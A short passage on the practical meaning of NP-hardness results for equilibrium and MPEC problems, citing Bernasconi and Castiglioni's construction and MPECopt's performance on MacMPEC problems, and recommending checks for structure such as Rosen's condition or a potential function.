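An NP-hardness result means that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some inputs. It does not show that these inputs resemble models used in practice, or that a problem of a given size is too hard to solve. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof, for example, uses more than 10¹⁹ copies of some variables and a tolerance below 10⁻⁴². On the MacMPEC problems, MPECopt stayed far below its exponential worst case.

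The results rule out a fast general solver with a guarantee, unless the complexity classes involved turn out to be easier than expected. So it is worth checking whether a particular model satisfies Rosen's condition, has a potential function, or has a follower with only a few constraints.
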